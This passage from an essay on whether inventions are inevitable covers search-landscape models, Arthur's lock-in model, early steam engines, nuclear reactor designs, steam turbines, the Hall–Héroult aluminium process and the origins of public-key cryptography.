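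At the other extreme, every part interacts with every other (K = N − 1). *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) explains why such a landscape has many peaks. Changing any part randomly redraws every part's contribution, so a design's quality is independent of its neighbours' quality. With ten parts, each design has ten neighbours one change away, and it has a 1/11 chance of being the best of those eleven designs, which would make it a peak. The expected number of peaks is therefore 2¹⁰/11, or about 93. Searchers typically get stuck after two or three changes. If they were equally likely to end at each of 93 peaks, two searchers would match about 1 per cent of the time. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because searchers reach some peaks from more starting points than others.

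Most real machines presumably fall between these extremes, where whether searchers reach the same result again depends on how finely the result is described. Durrett and Limic simulated an object with 256 parts in which each part's contribution depended on that part and one neighbour. The landscape had about 70 trillion peaks. Two designs picked at random would differ in 128 parts on average, but a typical peak differed from the best one in only 40 to 75. Searchers would almost never agree in every detail, but their designs would tend to have a lot in common. This resembles Kelly's picture of an expected type with accidental details.

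Durrett and Limic also show that when there are many parts and each interacts with only a few others, most peaks are about the same height. In such a landscape, no single solution is much more efficient than the ones where searchers usually stop. However, the model uses random numbers, and the physics of lamps or engines may not resemble them. Engineers can also change several parts at once, calculate before they build, and copy a rival who has found a higher peak.

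The result also depends on where the searchers start. Two searchers who begin with the same machine and always make the single change that helps most will finish at the same peak, however rugged the landscape is. Bell and Gray both started from the telegraph equipment of the 1870s, so their shared starting point could explain their matching results as much as a lack of alternatives could.

### Design choices in early steam engines

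Frenken and Nuvolari (2003), in *The early development of the steam engine*, applied a version of the NK model to a real technology. In their version, a design has several measures of performance, such as fuel economy, safety and maintenance cost, and users can weight them differently.

They illustrate it with an imaginary device that has three parts and therefore eight designs. Two are peaks, with overall scores of 0.85 and 0.60. One can use the designs' scores to calculate the match probability for searchers who start from a random design. If searchers accept any improvement they find, they end at each peak half the time, so the match probability is 0.50. If they always take the largest improvement, they reach the better peak from six of the eight starting points, and the match probability rises to about 0.63. Better searchers agree more often, but in this case some still finish at the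 poorer peak.

Frenken and Nuvolari identified seven design choices for the steam engine, including high or low steam pressure, one cylinder or two, and whether the steam condensed in a separate vessel. Six choices had two options and one had three, which gives 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible designs. They list 13 types that engineers developed up to 1812, about 7 per cent of the total. They reasonably take this as a sign that the search was selective, but it does not show that the other 179 designs would have failed. Some may have made no mechanical sense, and others may never have occurred to anyone.

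They then classified 1,369 engines built in Britain between 1760 and 1800. Of these, 844 were versions of Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 and 481 were versions of James Watt's, which burned much less coal because it condensed the steam outside the cylinder. The records show that the two designs coexisted for decades, although the traditional story is that Watt's replaced Newcomen's. Variety grew from the mid-1770s, and the pattern settled only in the late 1780s.

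Users had good reasons to choose different engines. A Newcomen engine cost between 75 and 95 per cent as much as a Watt engine of the same power, and it was easier to build and maintain. Coal mines could run it on poor coal they could not sell. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, mine owners preferred Watt's engine, and cotton spinners liked the smooth motion of his later rotary version.

Under the match formula, these counts give very different chances of a match depending on how broadly the engines are described. Two engines picked at random from the sample have a 29 per cent chance of being the same type and about a 50 per cent chance of belonging to the same family (Newcomen's, Watt's or one of three smaller ones). If the description is just "steam engine with a piston and cylinder", the chance is 100 per cent, because every engine in the sample fits it. Even the division between the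 two main families is debatable. *The structure of invention* treats Watt's engine as an improvement to Newcomen's rather than a new invention, because the separate condenser was a new component and not a new principle.

These percentages describe what people bought, and buyers copied each other, so they don't estimate how often independent inventors would agree. Patents also affected the mix, since Boulton and Watt, the firm that sold Watt's engines, charged high royalties. But royalties can't be the whole explanation, because an engineer reported in 1827, long after Watt's patent had expired, that coal mines everywhere still used Newcomen engines for pumping.

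Two engine designs used in Cornwall come close to supporting the objection from design. Jonathan Hornblower's engine passed the steam through two cylinders in turn, while Watt's used one. According to contemporary accounts, their fuel economy was very similar. Boulton and Watt threatened Hornblower's customers with legal action, which kept his sales down, and his design accounts for only 18 of the 1,369 engines. Two designs of similar merit therefore had very different success for reasons that had little to do with physics. But both relied on a separate condenser, so the designers' freedom was more in the engine's form than in its operating principle.

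In the same model, this freedom disappears if each measure of performance depends on only one part of the design, because engineers can then improve each measure without harming the rest. One design is best on every measure, so even users with different priorities will choose it, unless some users want a quality that others dislike.

### Arthur's model of which design survives

Two workable designs can appear at the same time without both surviving. The economist W. Brian Arthur introduces this problem in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with an island where everyone acquires a car at about the same time. Drivers can use either side of the road and have no preference. At first they use both sides, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else has a strong reason to join it. All drivers end up on the same side, and nothing about roads or cars determines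 which side it is.

His main model has two technologies, A and B, and a long line of buyers who must each choose one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A technology is also worth more to a buyer when more people have already adopted it, which economists call *increasing returns to adoption*. This can happen because makers learn from experience and improve later versions, or because users benefit from compatibility. The economic history entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting railways use it.

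Early buyers follow their own preference, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one each time, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Eventually chance gives one technology a large enough lead that even people who prefer the other buy it. Every later buyer does the same, since each purchase makes the leader more attractive to the next. This persistence of one design because of its early adoption is called *lock-in*. If a lead of five in either direction triggers lock-in, it happens after 25 buyers on average, and A and B are equally likely to win.

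Someone who knew everything about both technologies and the buyers' tastes, but not the order in which the buyers arrived, could predict that one technology would take over but not which one. Two histories with identical technologies and tastes would have the same winner only half the time. With *diminishing returns*, by contrast, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, as with hydroelectric power, where builders use the best dam sites first. In that version of the model, buyers switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market splits evenly whatever order they arrive in.

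The model describes adoption, since both technologies exist before it begins. It does not address whether somebody would invent A, but it does affect what can be inferred from everybody now using A. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. Nearly every clock now turns clockwise, but this does not show that their makers each discovered independently that clockwise is best.

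Lock-in can also preserve the worse of two designs. If A starts out slightly better, the first buyers choose it and it improves, while B never gets the use that might have made it better than A. Arthur suggests that this may have happened to steam cars. Petrol cars gained a temporary advantage between 1896 and 1898, and large manufacturers switched to them. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam car could weigh about as much as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur is rightly cautious about such claims, because a design study is much weaker evidence than experience with a car that millions of people have used. Economists have also used the model to explain why one type of nuclear reactor became dominant.

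Competing technologies with increasing returns can share the market if the benefits of further adoption level off, or if the technologies suit different users, as the steam engines did. The basic model assumes that nobody owns either technology. A company that owned B could sell it at a loss early on to stop A from getting ahead, and the result would then depend on strategy as well as luck.

Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that the prevailing view among economists, that markets choose the best technology, holds only under certain conditions. Arguments for inevitability depend on the same conditions. With constant or diminishing returns, accidents average out, and the mix of designs reflects costs and preferences. With strong increasing returns, a small early subsidy or a lucky order can change the outcome, while the same subsidy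 a few years later would have no effect. A design that was avoidable at first can therefore become very hard to displace.

### Tight constraints and shared mistakes

None of these models shows that designers usually have a wide choice. If physics or cost leaves only one good design, as it nearly did with tungsten filaments, the probability that a team chooses it is close to 1, and separate teams will match. If teams worked independently and tried a range of designs, a high match rate among them would be good evidence of such a constraint.

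But people can also agree, even about natural facts, because they share a mistaken assumption or a faulty instrument. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz and the astronomer Simon Newcomb each calculated how long the Sun could have been shining. Helmholtz got about 22 million years and Newcomb about 18 million, but the real figure is about 4.6 billion. Both assumed that the Sun's heat came from its own contraction, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. The match formula measures agreement, which is evidence of truth only if the errors are independent too.

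Shared circumstances can affect designs in the same way. Suppose there are five equally good lamps, and in any one society a local accident, such as which material is cheap, gives one lamp a probability of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each. Two inventors in that society will match 65 per cent of the time. If the accident in each society is independently and equally likely to favour any of the five lamps, two inventors from different societies will match only 20 per cent of the time. Inventors who read the same journals and bought the same wire are like inventors from the same society, so even a perfect record of such pairs could make the form of a technology look far more settled than it is.

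## Nuclear reactors and steam turbines, where shared physics led to different machines

During the Second World War, secrecy cut nuclear physicists in several countries off from one another. They had much the same training and had read the same journals until about 1940. They all wanted to know whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The answer depended on natural regularities that were the same everywhere, and they arrived at the same formula. After the war, their countries used this physics to build power stations with different designs.

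### The four-factor formula

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the *fission* releases heat and two or three new neutrons. A chain reaction sustains itself if, on average, one of these splits another nucleus. Most reactors rely mainly on the fission of uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Slow neutrons split it far more readily than fast ones, so reactor builders add a *moderator*, such as graphite or water, whose atoms slow the neutrons through collisions. The moderator and the much more common uranium-238 absorb many neutrons before they can cause a fission.

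The four-factor formula adds up these gains and losses:

k = ε × p × f × η

Here *k* is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one, in a reactor so large that none leak out. The values below are illustrative but close to those for natural uranium in graphite.

| Factor | What it represents | Value | Neutrons, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | A small bonus from neutrons that split nuclei while still fast | 1.03 | 103 |
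| p | The share that slow down without uranium-238 capturing them | 0.88 | 91 |
| f | The share of slow neutrons that the fuel absorbs, and not the moderator or other materials | 0.89 | 81 |
| η | New neutrons for each slow neutron the fuel absorbs | 1.33 | 107 |

A hundred neutrons become 107, so *k* is 1.07 and the reaction can sustain itself as long as fewer than seven of the 107 leak out.

The historian Spencer Weart, in *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977), found that physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States had discovered this formula independently at least six times. Most of the groups then ignored it. Only the French and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago combined it with experiments, and they did so in entirely different ways. Weart concluded that the repeated discovery does not show that physics developed "inevitably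 in a unique pattern".

It is not surprising that so many people found the formula, since anyone who lists what can happen to a neutron and multiplies the probabilities will get something like it. The formula is a law on the scale from measured quantity to form, because another physicist might sort the losses under different headings but would predict the same *k* from the same measurements.

The groups used the formula differently because of war, money and a bad measurement. The French team broke up when Germany invaded in 1940, while Fermi's had government money and hundreds of tonnes of graphite. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure, and German physicists then relied on heavy water as a moderator. These differences show that knowing a regularity doesn't determine what people do with it.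 They are weaker evidence that the physics itself could have been different, because no group produced a rival theory that worked as well.

### How separate the groups were

The physicists took only the last steps in the complete isolation that Weart described. Weart's earlier article *Scientists with a secret* (1976) shows how much knowledge they already shared. News of fission spread in January 1939. By March, journals had reported that fission releases neutrons and that uranium-235 is the isotope responsible. In the spring of 1939 a few physicists in America tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing, but censorship was not fairly complete until more than a year later. By January 1940 a review of the subject could cite nearly a hundred papers.

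The groups also knew each other. Fermi, then at Columbia University in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February 1939 that he was trying to understand fission and assumed every nuclear physics laboratory was doing the same. Joliot's colleague Hans Halban was a close friend of Victor Weisskopf, one of the physicists in America who wanted secrecy. The goal was also an old one, and Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, in *Nuclear Fission*, traced four decades of earlier speculation about "harnessing the energy of the atom".

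According to Weart, physicists in all four countries separately concluded between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable moderator. This is good evidence about timing, because it shows that the idea of a reactor appeared in four places within about a year of people learning about fission. But like Bell and Gray, these physicists shared a starting point, so we can't infer from their agreement whether a separate scientific tradition would have followed the same path.

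The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before fission was discovered, and for more than five years he alone concentrated on it. Leading British physicists told him it was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. For early 1939, Weart found only one group, at Columbia, doing an experiment similar to that of Joliot's team, which believed that scientists everywhere were looking for the neutrons that fission releases. Two groups barely satisfy Merton's condition about the number of investigators, yet both got the result by mid-March, within days of each other.

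### Four kinds of power reactor

A power reactor needs a fuel, a moderator, and a *coolant* to carry the heat away. The four-factor formula rules out some combinations. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, absorbs so many neutrons that *k* stays below 1 with natural uranium. Builders must therefore use either *enriched* uranium, which contains a larger share of uranium-235, or a moderator that absorbs fewer neutrons. Two such moderators are heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, and very pure graphite.

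A country that uses heavy water can do without an enrichment plant but must make large quantities of an expensive liquid, according to Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*. Physics left engineers with this trade-off, and they settled it differently in different countries. The last two columns of the table come from *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*, a count by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

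| Family | Moderator and coolant | An early power station | Reactors operating | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water for both | Shippingport, United States, 1957 | 350 | 90% |
| Heavy water | Usually heavy water for both | NPD, Canada, 1962 | 46 | 6% |
| Gas-cooled graphite | Graphite and carbon dioxide | Calder Hall, Britain, 1956 | 8 | 1% |
| Water-cooled graphite | Graphite and ordinary water | Obninsk, Soviet Union, 1954 | 10 | 2% |

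The United States had enrichment plants left over from the war. Its navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and ordinary water allows a compact core because it slows neutrons over a short distance. The Shippingport reactor was based on the navy's design. The government also paid for much of the later development. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40 per cent of the commission's share. Congress also limited the industry's liability for accidents. By one highly uncertain estimate, this limit was worth at least as much through 2005 as the commission's whole civil reactor research budget for 1954 to 1972.

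Canada had no enrichment plant, but it had experience with heavy water, partly because of the French team, one of the two groups that had combined the four-factor formula with experiment. When Germany invaded France, Halban and his colleague Lew Kowarski fled to Britain with the French stock of heavy water. Both later worked in Canada, where Kowarski led the construction of the first Canadian reactor. This work influenced the design of Canada's power reactors, known as CANDU, which also used heavy water and ran on natural uranium.

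Britain had little enriched uranium to spare for power stations in the early 1950s. Its first power reactors, the Magnox type, used natural uranium metal, graphite and carbon dioxide, and were developed from military reactors. The Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR) developed this design further and used lightly enriched uranium oxide. The Soviet Union's water-cooled graphite reactors also had military predecessors. They used many separate tubes, which factories could make for assembly on site, so they did not need one very large steel vessel.

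All four reactor families began supplying electricity within eight years of each other, so their timing varied much less than their designs. That timing depended on government support as well as knowledge. The US Department of Energy says federal policy directed the development of commercial reactors and gave electricity companies incentives to invest in them. Governments elsewhere also paid for the early stations. Without that spending, the same physics could have gone unused for longer.

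### Whether light water won through lock-in or on merit

Most operating reactors now use light water. Most of these are *pressurised water reactors* (PWRs), in which high pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling and a separate circuit makes the steam. In *boiling water reactors*, the water boils in the core. The IAEA counts 307 PWRs and 43 boiling water reactors among the 417 reactors in operation. Another 23 reactors are in suspended operation, 21 of them light-water reactors. PWRs make up 55 of the 62 units in the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025), which lists one heavy-water reactor and no graphite reactors of either family.

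Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water reactors came to dominate through lock-in, the process in Arthur's model. He noted that many considered light water inferior to other technologies, and attributed its success largely to the US Navy's early adoption and heavy development of it. When a market for civil power opened, light water was so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up. Each new plant gave builders and operators experience that made the next one easier to sell. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse also sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices that turned out to be far below cost. Early losses of this kind can tip such a market toward one technology.

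Trade writers have largely accepted this account. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that in the first years of civil nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed set to dominate, and that light water was not an obvious choice over them or over heavy water. Yet by the end of 1975, according to a passage in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, American light-water technology completely dominated the world market, and CANDU was the only surviving competitor. Britain and France had spent 15 years trying to make gas-graphite the world's standard design, and sold their last such plant to Spain in 1967.

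The first argument that light water won on merit is that its reactors could be smaller. Atomic Insights' *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors* points out that carbon dioxide carries heat away less well than water and that Magnox fuel could not run very hot. A Magnox reactor therefore had to be several times larger than a water reactor with the same output. It also needed a large, precisely made graphite structure and a very large pressure vessel. In 1969 the French government gave up its own gas-graphite design for new stations in favour of American light-water technology, despite the national pride and money it had invested. The Soviet Union, largely outside the American companies' market, developed its own PWR and eventually built more of them than of its graphite reactors. The Soviet case is only partly independent evidence, because Soviet engineers could read about American work and also had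 submarines to power.

Supporters also cite the operating record of light-water reactors. Nuclear Engineering International argues that their continuing dominance is unsurprising because they have shown they can operate safely and reliably for more than 50 years. This is a sensible reason for an electricity company to buy one now, but it does not help to decide between the two explanations, because a design that wins through lock-in also accumulates the longest record while its rivals have no chance to establish their own.

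Britain's experience is ambiguous in the same way. In 1972 Arthur Hawkins, who ran the state electricity company, called the 1965 decision to build AGRs an economic catastrophe. *Why British nuclear flopped* argues that technology only partly explains the failure. It says that opinion turned against nuclear power only after Britain had switched to American technology in the 1980s, and that even the clumsiest British reactors ran efficiently once better managers took them over. If so, some of the AGR's bad reputation came from the people who built and ran it. But this doesn't show that an AGR would have matched a PWR on cost if both had received the same investment.

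Cowan's argument explains well why buyers had stopped considering the alternatives by the 1970s. It is less convincing on whether light water was inferior, because most of its rivals, like Arthur's steam car, were never used on a comparable scale. The navy also had a good engineering reason to choose a compact reactor, so light water's early advantage wasn't pure chance. That submarine requirement did much to determine which reactors went into power stations on land, even though a compact core matters less there. Heavy water is the best evidence that a different outcome could have lasted, because 46 such reactors are still running. Gas-cooled graphite is weaker evidence, because the size of those reactors was a disadvantage from the start.

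### Four ways to use fast steam

Nearly all of these reactors, whatever their moderator, boil water to drive a steam turbine connected to a generator. The steam turbine also had several inventors, including Gustaf de Laval in Sweden, Charles Parsons in Britain, Auguste Rateau in France and Charles Curtis in the United States. Edward Constant, a historian of technology, studied these four in *On the Diversity and Co-Evolution of Technological Multiples* (1978).

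The idea of turning a wheel with steam was very old. Technics History's *Steam Revolution* mentions Heron of Alexandria's spinning steam device and a seventeenth-century woodcut by Giovanni Branca of a steam jet striking a paddlewheel. The idea was difficult to put into practice because steam is much less dense than water, so a jet of it must move extremely fast to deliver useful power. In 1784 James Watt heard of a possible rival engine driven by steam jets. He calculated that the jets would have to leave the ends of its rotor at about 1,300 feet per second, and concluded that the engine was not a threat.

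Simple algebra shows why the wheel has to be so fast as well. Suppose steam leaves a nozzle at speed *v* and strikes a curved blade moving at speed *u*. The steam catches up with the blade at *v − u*. If the blade turns it right round, the steam leaves backwards at the same speed relative to the blade. Relative to the ground, it then moves at *u − (v − u)*, or *2u − v*. When *u* is half of *v*, this is zero and the steam has given all its motion to the wheel. The French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda stated the general principle for water wheels in 1767, when he wrote that water should enter without shock and leave without velocity.

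Steam that expands all at once can reach about 1,000 metres per second, so the blades should move at about 500. A wheel 30 centimetres across would have to turn about 32,000 times a minute. The four inventors dealt with this in different ways:

- De Laval accepted the speed. He patented a turbine in 1882 in which a steam jet struck a single wheel, and a few years later added an hourglass-shaped nozzle that made the jet supersonic. His rotors turned tens of thousands of times a minute, but his bearings and reduction gears could not withstand the most efficient speed.
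- Parsons, in 1884, sent steam through a long row of bladed rotors so that its pressure fell a little at each. The steam expanded in the moving blades as well as in the fixed ones between them, and pushed the moving blades backwards as it left. Engineers call this a reaction turbine.
- Rateau also divided the pressure drop into steps, in the late 1890s, but his steam expanded only in fixed nozzles. After each set of nozzles it struck a wheel, much as in de Laval's machine. This is an *impulse* turbine with several pressure stages.
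- Curtis, who took out patents in 1896, let the steam reach a high speed and then took that speed away gradually. It passed through two or more rows of moving blades, with fixed blades between them to turn it round.

A jet's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so expanding the steam in four equal steps produces jets half as fast as a single expansion would. In Curtis's arrangement, each row of moving blades slows the steam by *2u*, so two rows need a blade speed of only a quarter of *v*. The table compares the four designs, assuming no friction and steam that meets the blades head-on.

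| Design | Arrangement in the example | Best blade speed |
|---|---|---|
| De Laval | One expansion, one row of moving blades | 500 metres per second |
| Curtis | One expansion, two rows of moving blades | 250 metres per second |
| Rateau | Four pressure steps, one wheel after each | 250 metres per second |
| Parsons | Sixteen reaction stages | About 180 metres per second |

Curtis's and Rateau's designs reach the same blade speed here by different means. Curtis's needs fewer parts, but Rateau's loses less energy to friction because the steam passes the blades more slowly, so a designer could have reason to prefer either.

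### Constant's case against counting one invention

Constant held that these were four different machines and that the phrase "steam turbine" makes them look like one invention made four times.

The match count from the previous section depends on how the inventions are described. Four inventors form six pairs, and all six match if the description is "a wheel that steam turns". Three pairs match as impulse turbines, and one pair, Parsons and Rateau, matches as turbines that divide the pressure drop into steps. No pair matches if the description covers the whole method of dealing with the steam's speed.

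There is good reason to use Constant's narrow description here, though a defender of inevitability could call the choice arbitrary. The broad description fits Branca's woodcut just as well as it fits de Laval's turbine, so it leaves out everything that was new in the 1880s. The speed of steam had stopped earlier inventors, and each of the four solved that problem differently.

Patents may have made the designs more varied than they would otherwise have been. Westinghouse held the American rights to Parsons's turbine, and its rival General Electric took up Curtis's. A company whose rival holds the rights to one design has a reason to want another, as Watt did when he devised his sun-and-planet gear. But engineers kept using the methods of Parsons, Rateau and Curtis, often in the same machine, with a Curtis wheel where the steam entered and other stages behind it. They could combine the methods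 because each did something the others didn't.

### What electricity did to the designs

Constant also argued that turbines developed together with electrical generating systems, and that this influenced which designs lasted. Electric lighting was spreading quickly, and Technics History gives estimates of 250,000 incandescent lamps in use in the United States in 1885, three million in 1890 and 18 million by the turn of the century. Generators turned several times as fast as an ordinary steam engine, so engineers had to connect the two with belts, which wasted energy, or build faster engines.

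Parsons's employers had moved him into electric lighting, and he designed his turbine to match the speed of a generator. De Laval had made his money from a spinning cream separator, and he used his turbines to drive separators before he bought an electric light company. Small, very fast turbines suited separators but were a poor fit for power stations, because large generators could not turn nearly as fast and gears for that much power were hard to make.

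Power stations then grew beyond what piston engines could comfortably supply. By 1903 one London company needed 49 engines to produce about 9 megawatts. Edwin Reynolds's engines for New York's railways produced 12,000 horsepower each, but one weighed 720 tons with its generator, and the city's new subway was expected to need eleven. Turbines produced more power from a smaller machine. Most later turbines used Parsons's long shaft with many rotors, and de Laval's single wheel survived mainly in smaller equipment.

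Makers also changed the generators, giving them long, narrow rotors that could withstand a turbine's speed. The frequency of the electricity supply then restricted what turbine designers could do. A simple two-pole generator must turn at exactly 3,600 revolutions a minute on a 60-hertz network and 3,000 on a 50-hertz one. Engineers had settled on these frequencies for reasons other than the physics of steam. The turbine, like Edison's filament, had to fit the system around it, and a network with a different frequency would have favoured somewhat different turbines.

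### Why four turbines came so close together

Constant may be right about form, but all four turbines arrived within about 15 years. The first came nearly a century after Watt's calculation and about 50 years after Benoît Fourneyron won a French prize in 1833 for an efficient water turbine. According to Technics History, dozens of inventors, including the engine designer Richard Trevithick, tried and failed to build a steam turbine in the meantime. De Laval and Parsons then succeeded within two years of each other.

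This reply is strong on timing. The failures show that people wanted a steam turbine long before the 1880s, so a lack of interest alone can't explain the delay. By the 1880s, mills could supply good steel in quantity, machine tools were more precise, and designers could use mathematics where trial and error had failed. Demand for electricity arrived at about the same time and gave inventors more reason to try, so we can't separate the effect of better materials from that of a larger market in this history.

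The four designs do not count as four independent inventions, though. Turbomachinery Magazine's *How modern steam turbines came to be* puts de Laval's work only a year or so before Parsons's, so those two plausibly worked independently. Rateau and Curtis came more than a decade later, when Parsons's turbines were already on sale and anyone could read his patents. They knew that a practical steam turbine was possible, which nobody had known in 1880. Their machines are good evidence that designers had a choice of methods, but they add little to the evidence that someone else would soon have built the first practical turbine.

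### Pelton wheels

Constant's other case was the Pelton water wheel, in which a jet of water strikes cups around the rim. It came from the gold-mining districts of California, where streams fell so far that a small amount of water could deliver a lot of power. According to Invention & Technology, Samuel Knight, who founded a machine shop to supply the mines, was one of several inventors experimenting with such wheels to drive hoists and ore-crushing stamps.

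These inventors had more in common than the makers of steam turbines did, since they agreed on the operating principle and differed mainly in the shape of the cup. Their water left the nozzle at a speed an ordinary iron wheel could handle, so nobody had to invent a way to divide its speed among several rotors. By the same algebra as for steam, the best cup turns the water around and lets it fall away with almost no speed left. But a single cup that sends water straight back throws it into the incoming jet. Lester Pelton's cup avoided this with a ridge down the middle that split the jet and sent the halves out to either side. In a trial at a Californian mine in 1883, his wheel was clearly more efficient than its competitors.

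California mine owners could measure which wheel got the most work from the same water, and the result did not depend on how many people had already bought one. Engineers still use Pelton's split cup where water falls from a great height. A single wheel was enough for water, but de Laval could not run one at its best speed with steam. Under the same physics, steam turbine designers therefore had several workable options, while the Californians had little to disagree about except the design of the cup.

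## Inventions that repeated closely, and what set their timing

The inventors of the Pelton wheel and its rivals could look at each other's machines, so copying may explain some of the similarities between their designs. Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, however, had no contact when each found a way to make cheap aluminium in 1886. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral that melts at about 1,000 °C, and passed an electric current through the liquid to separate the metal. Smelters still use this method, the Hall–Héroult process. Barnett and colleagues cite it as evidence that technology is discovered. It supports their argument better than the steam turbine would, because Hall and Héroult used the same main ingredients as well as the same operating principle.

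### Why aluminium left few choices

Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but it bonds very tightly to oxygen. Ironmakers remove the oxygen from their ore by heating it with carbon. Doing this with aluminium oxide requires around 2,000 °C, and much of the metal then combines with the carbon. In the 1850s the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville made some aluminium by reacting aluminium chloride with sodium, but sodium was expensive. Aluminium then cost as much as silver, according to Beck's *Hall and Héroult and the Discovery of Aluminum Electrolysis*.

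An electric current can also split a compound, but Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall* explains that passing a current through an aluminium salt in water yields aluminium hydroxide instead of the metal. The experimenter therefore has to work without water. Pure aluminium oxide melts at over 2,000 °C, which is too hot for most vessels, so the oxide has to be dissolved in a molten solvent. The solvent must melt at a manageable temperature, dissolve the oxide, and withstand the current better than the oxide does. Cryolite is one of very few substances that meet all three conditions.

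Much of this invention was therefore the discovery of a natural fact, that molten cryolite dissolves aluminium oxide. Anyone who tests this, in Ohio or in France, will get the same result.

Aluminium could also be made without cryolite. Deville and the German chemist Robert Bunsen both obtained it in 1854 by passing a current through a molten chloride, and in the 1970s the American company Alcoa built a plant that used a chloride process, then gave it up. Like Watt's sun-and-planet gear, which lost to the crank, these alternatives worked but did not prevail. Hall's patent gave competitors a strong reason to find another solvent, and the magazine Distillations dates the last major patent dispute to 1903. No alternative displaced cryolite, which is better evidence that the choice was tightly constrained than the fact that Hall and Héroult both made it.

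Hall and Héroult had also joined a search that was already under way. Distillations traces the wider research on aluminium to the 1850s. At 15, Héroult read Deville's book on the metal, and Hall's chemistry professor told him that whoever could make it cheaply from its oxide would earn a fortune. They started from similar knowledge, as Bell and Gray did. We don't know how many others tried different methods and failed, so we can't estimate how often a new searcher would have chosen cryolite.

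### Cheap electricity, and what still differed

Hall succeeded in making aluminum on 23 February 1886, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*, and Héroult applied for his French patent on 23 April. Hall applied for his own patent in July and then learned of Héroult's. He established his priority in the United States partly with two postmarked letters to his brother.

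Producing a kilogram of aluminium by electrolysis takes about 3,000 ampere-hours of charge. Hall used batteries that produced current by dissolving zinc. The process needs at least three such battery cells in series, which would together dissolve about 11 kilograms of zinc per kilogram of aluminium, even with no waste. Héroult's mother gave him her last 50,000 francs to buy a dynamo, a machine that generates current from motion. At its full 400 amperes, the dynamo could in principle have made about three kilograms of aluminium a day in a single electrolytic cell, using only the fuel or falling water that turned it.

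The dynamo made aluminium smelting profitable, but it wasn't necessary for the discovery. Batteries like Hall's had existed since about 1840, and chemists were already working with cryolite by the mid-1850s. Somebody could have produced Hall's few globules of aluminium thirty years earlier, though only as a laboratory curiosity. The lag therefore had more to do with the cost of current than with missing chemical knowledge.

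The two men's equipment differed more than their chemistry. Hall heated his mixture on a petrol stove, in an iron tube lined with clay, and at first got only a grey deposit that was probably silicon. He then changed the lining to graphite and added aluminium fluoride, which lowered the melting point. His first commercial cells were steel boxes lined with carbon, with carbon rods three inches thick carrying current into the liquid. Beck says many modern cells keep this basic design, but other smelters have used a carbon paste that bakes solid inside the cell, so the equipment could still vary after the chemistry was settled.

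### Sending secrets without sharing a key

Public-key cryptography is a second close match, and its inventors had even less contact. For most of history, anyone sending a coded message first had to get a secret key to the recipient. The key is the setting that scrambles and unscrambles messages, so an eavesdropper who copies it can read everything. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending couriers across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases, and the American government shipping its keys by the ton.

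Singh explains the solution with padlocks. Bob makes hundreds of identical padlocks, leaves them in post offices and keeps the only key that opens them. Alice puts her message in a box, snaps one of the padlocks shut and posts the box to Bob. Anyone can send Bob a locked box this way, and he never has to send out his key. The mathematical version needs an operation that is easy to do but very hard to undo without a secret. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers (numbers that only 1 and themselves divide exactly), but recovering the primes from the product can take impossibly long.

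James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had this idea in 1969. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces had trouble managing their huge numbers of keys, but everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a system in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the noise can't remove it. Ellis realised that the recipient could take part in the scrambling.

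In his January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis proved that secure non-secret encryption could exist, but his proof used impossibly large look-up tables. He had no practical version, and he later wrote that his number theory was too weak to find one.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a method that uses two primes. For example, the recipient picks 3 and 5 and announces their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender multiplies fifteen 2s together to get 32,768, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient uses the primes to work backwards. Multiplying three 8s gives 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 with both remainders is 2, the original message. Anyone can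 split 15 into its primes, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

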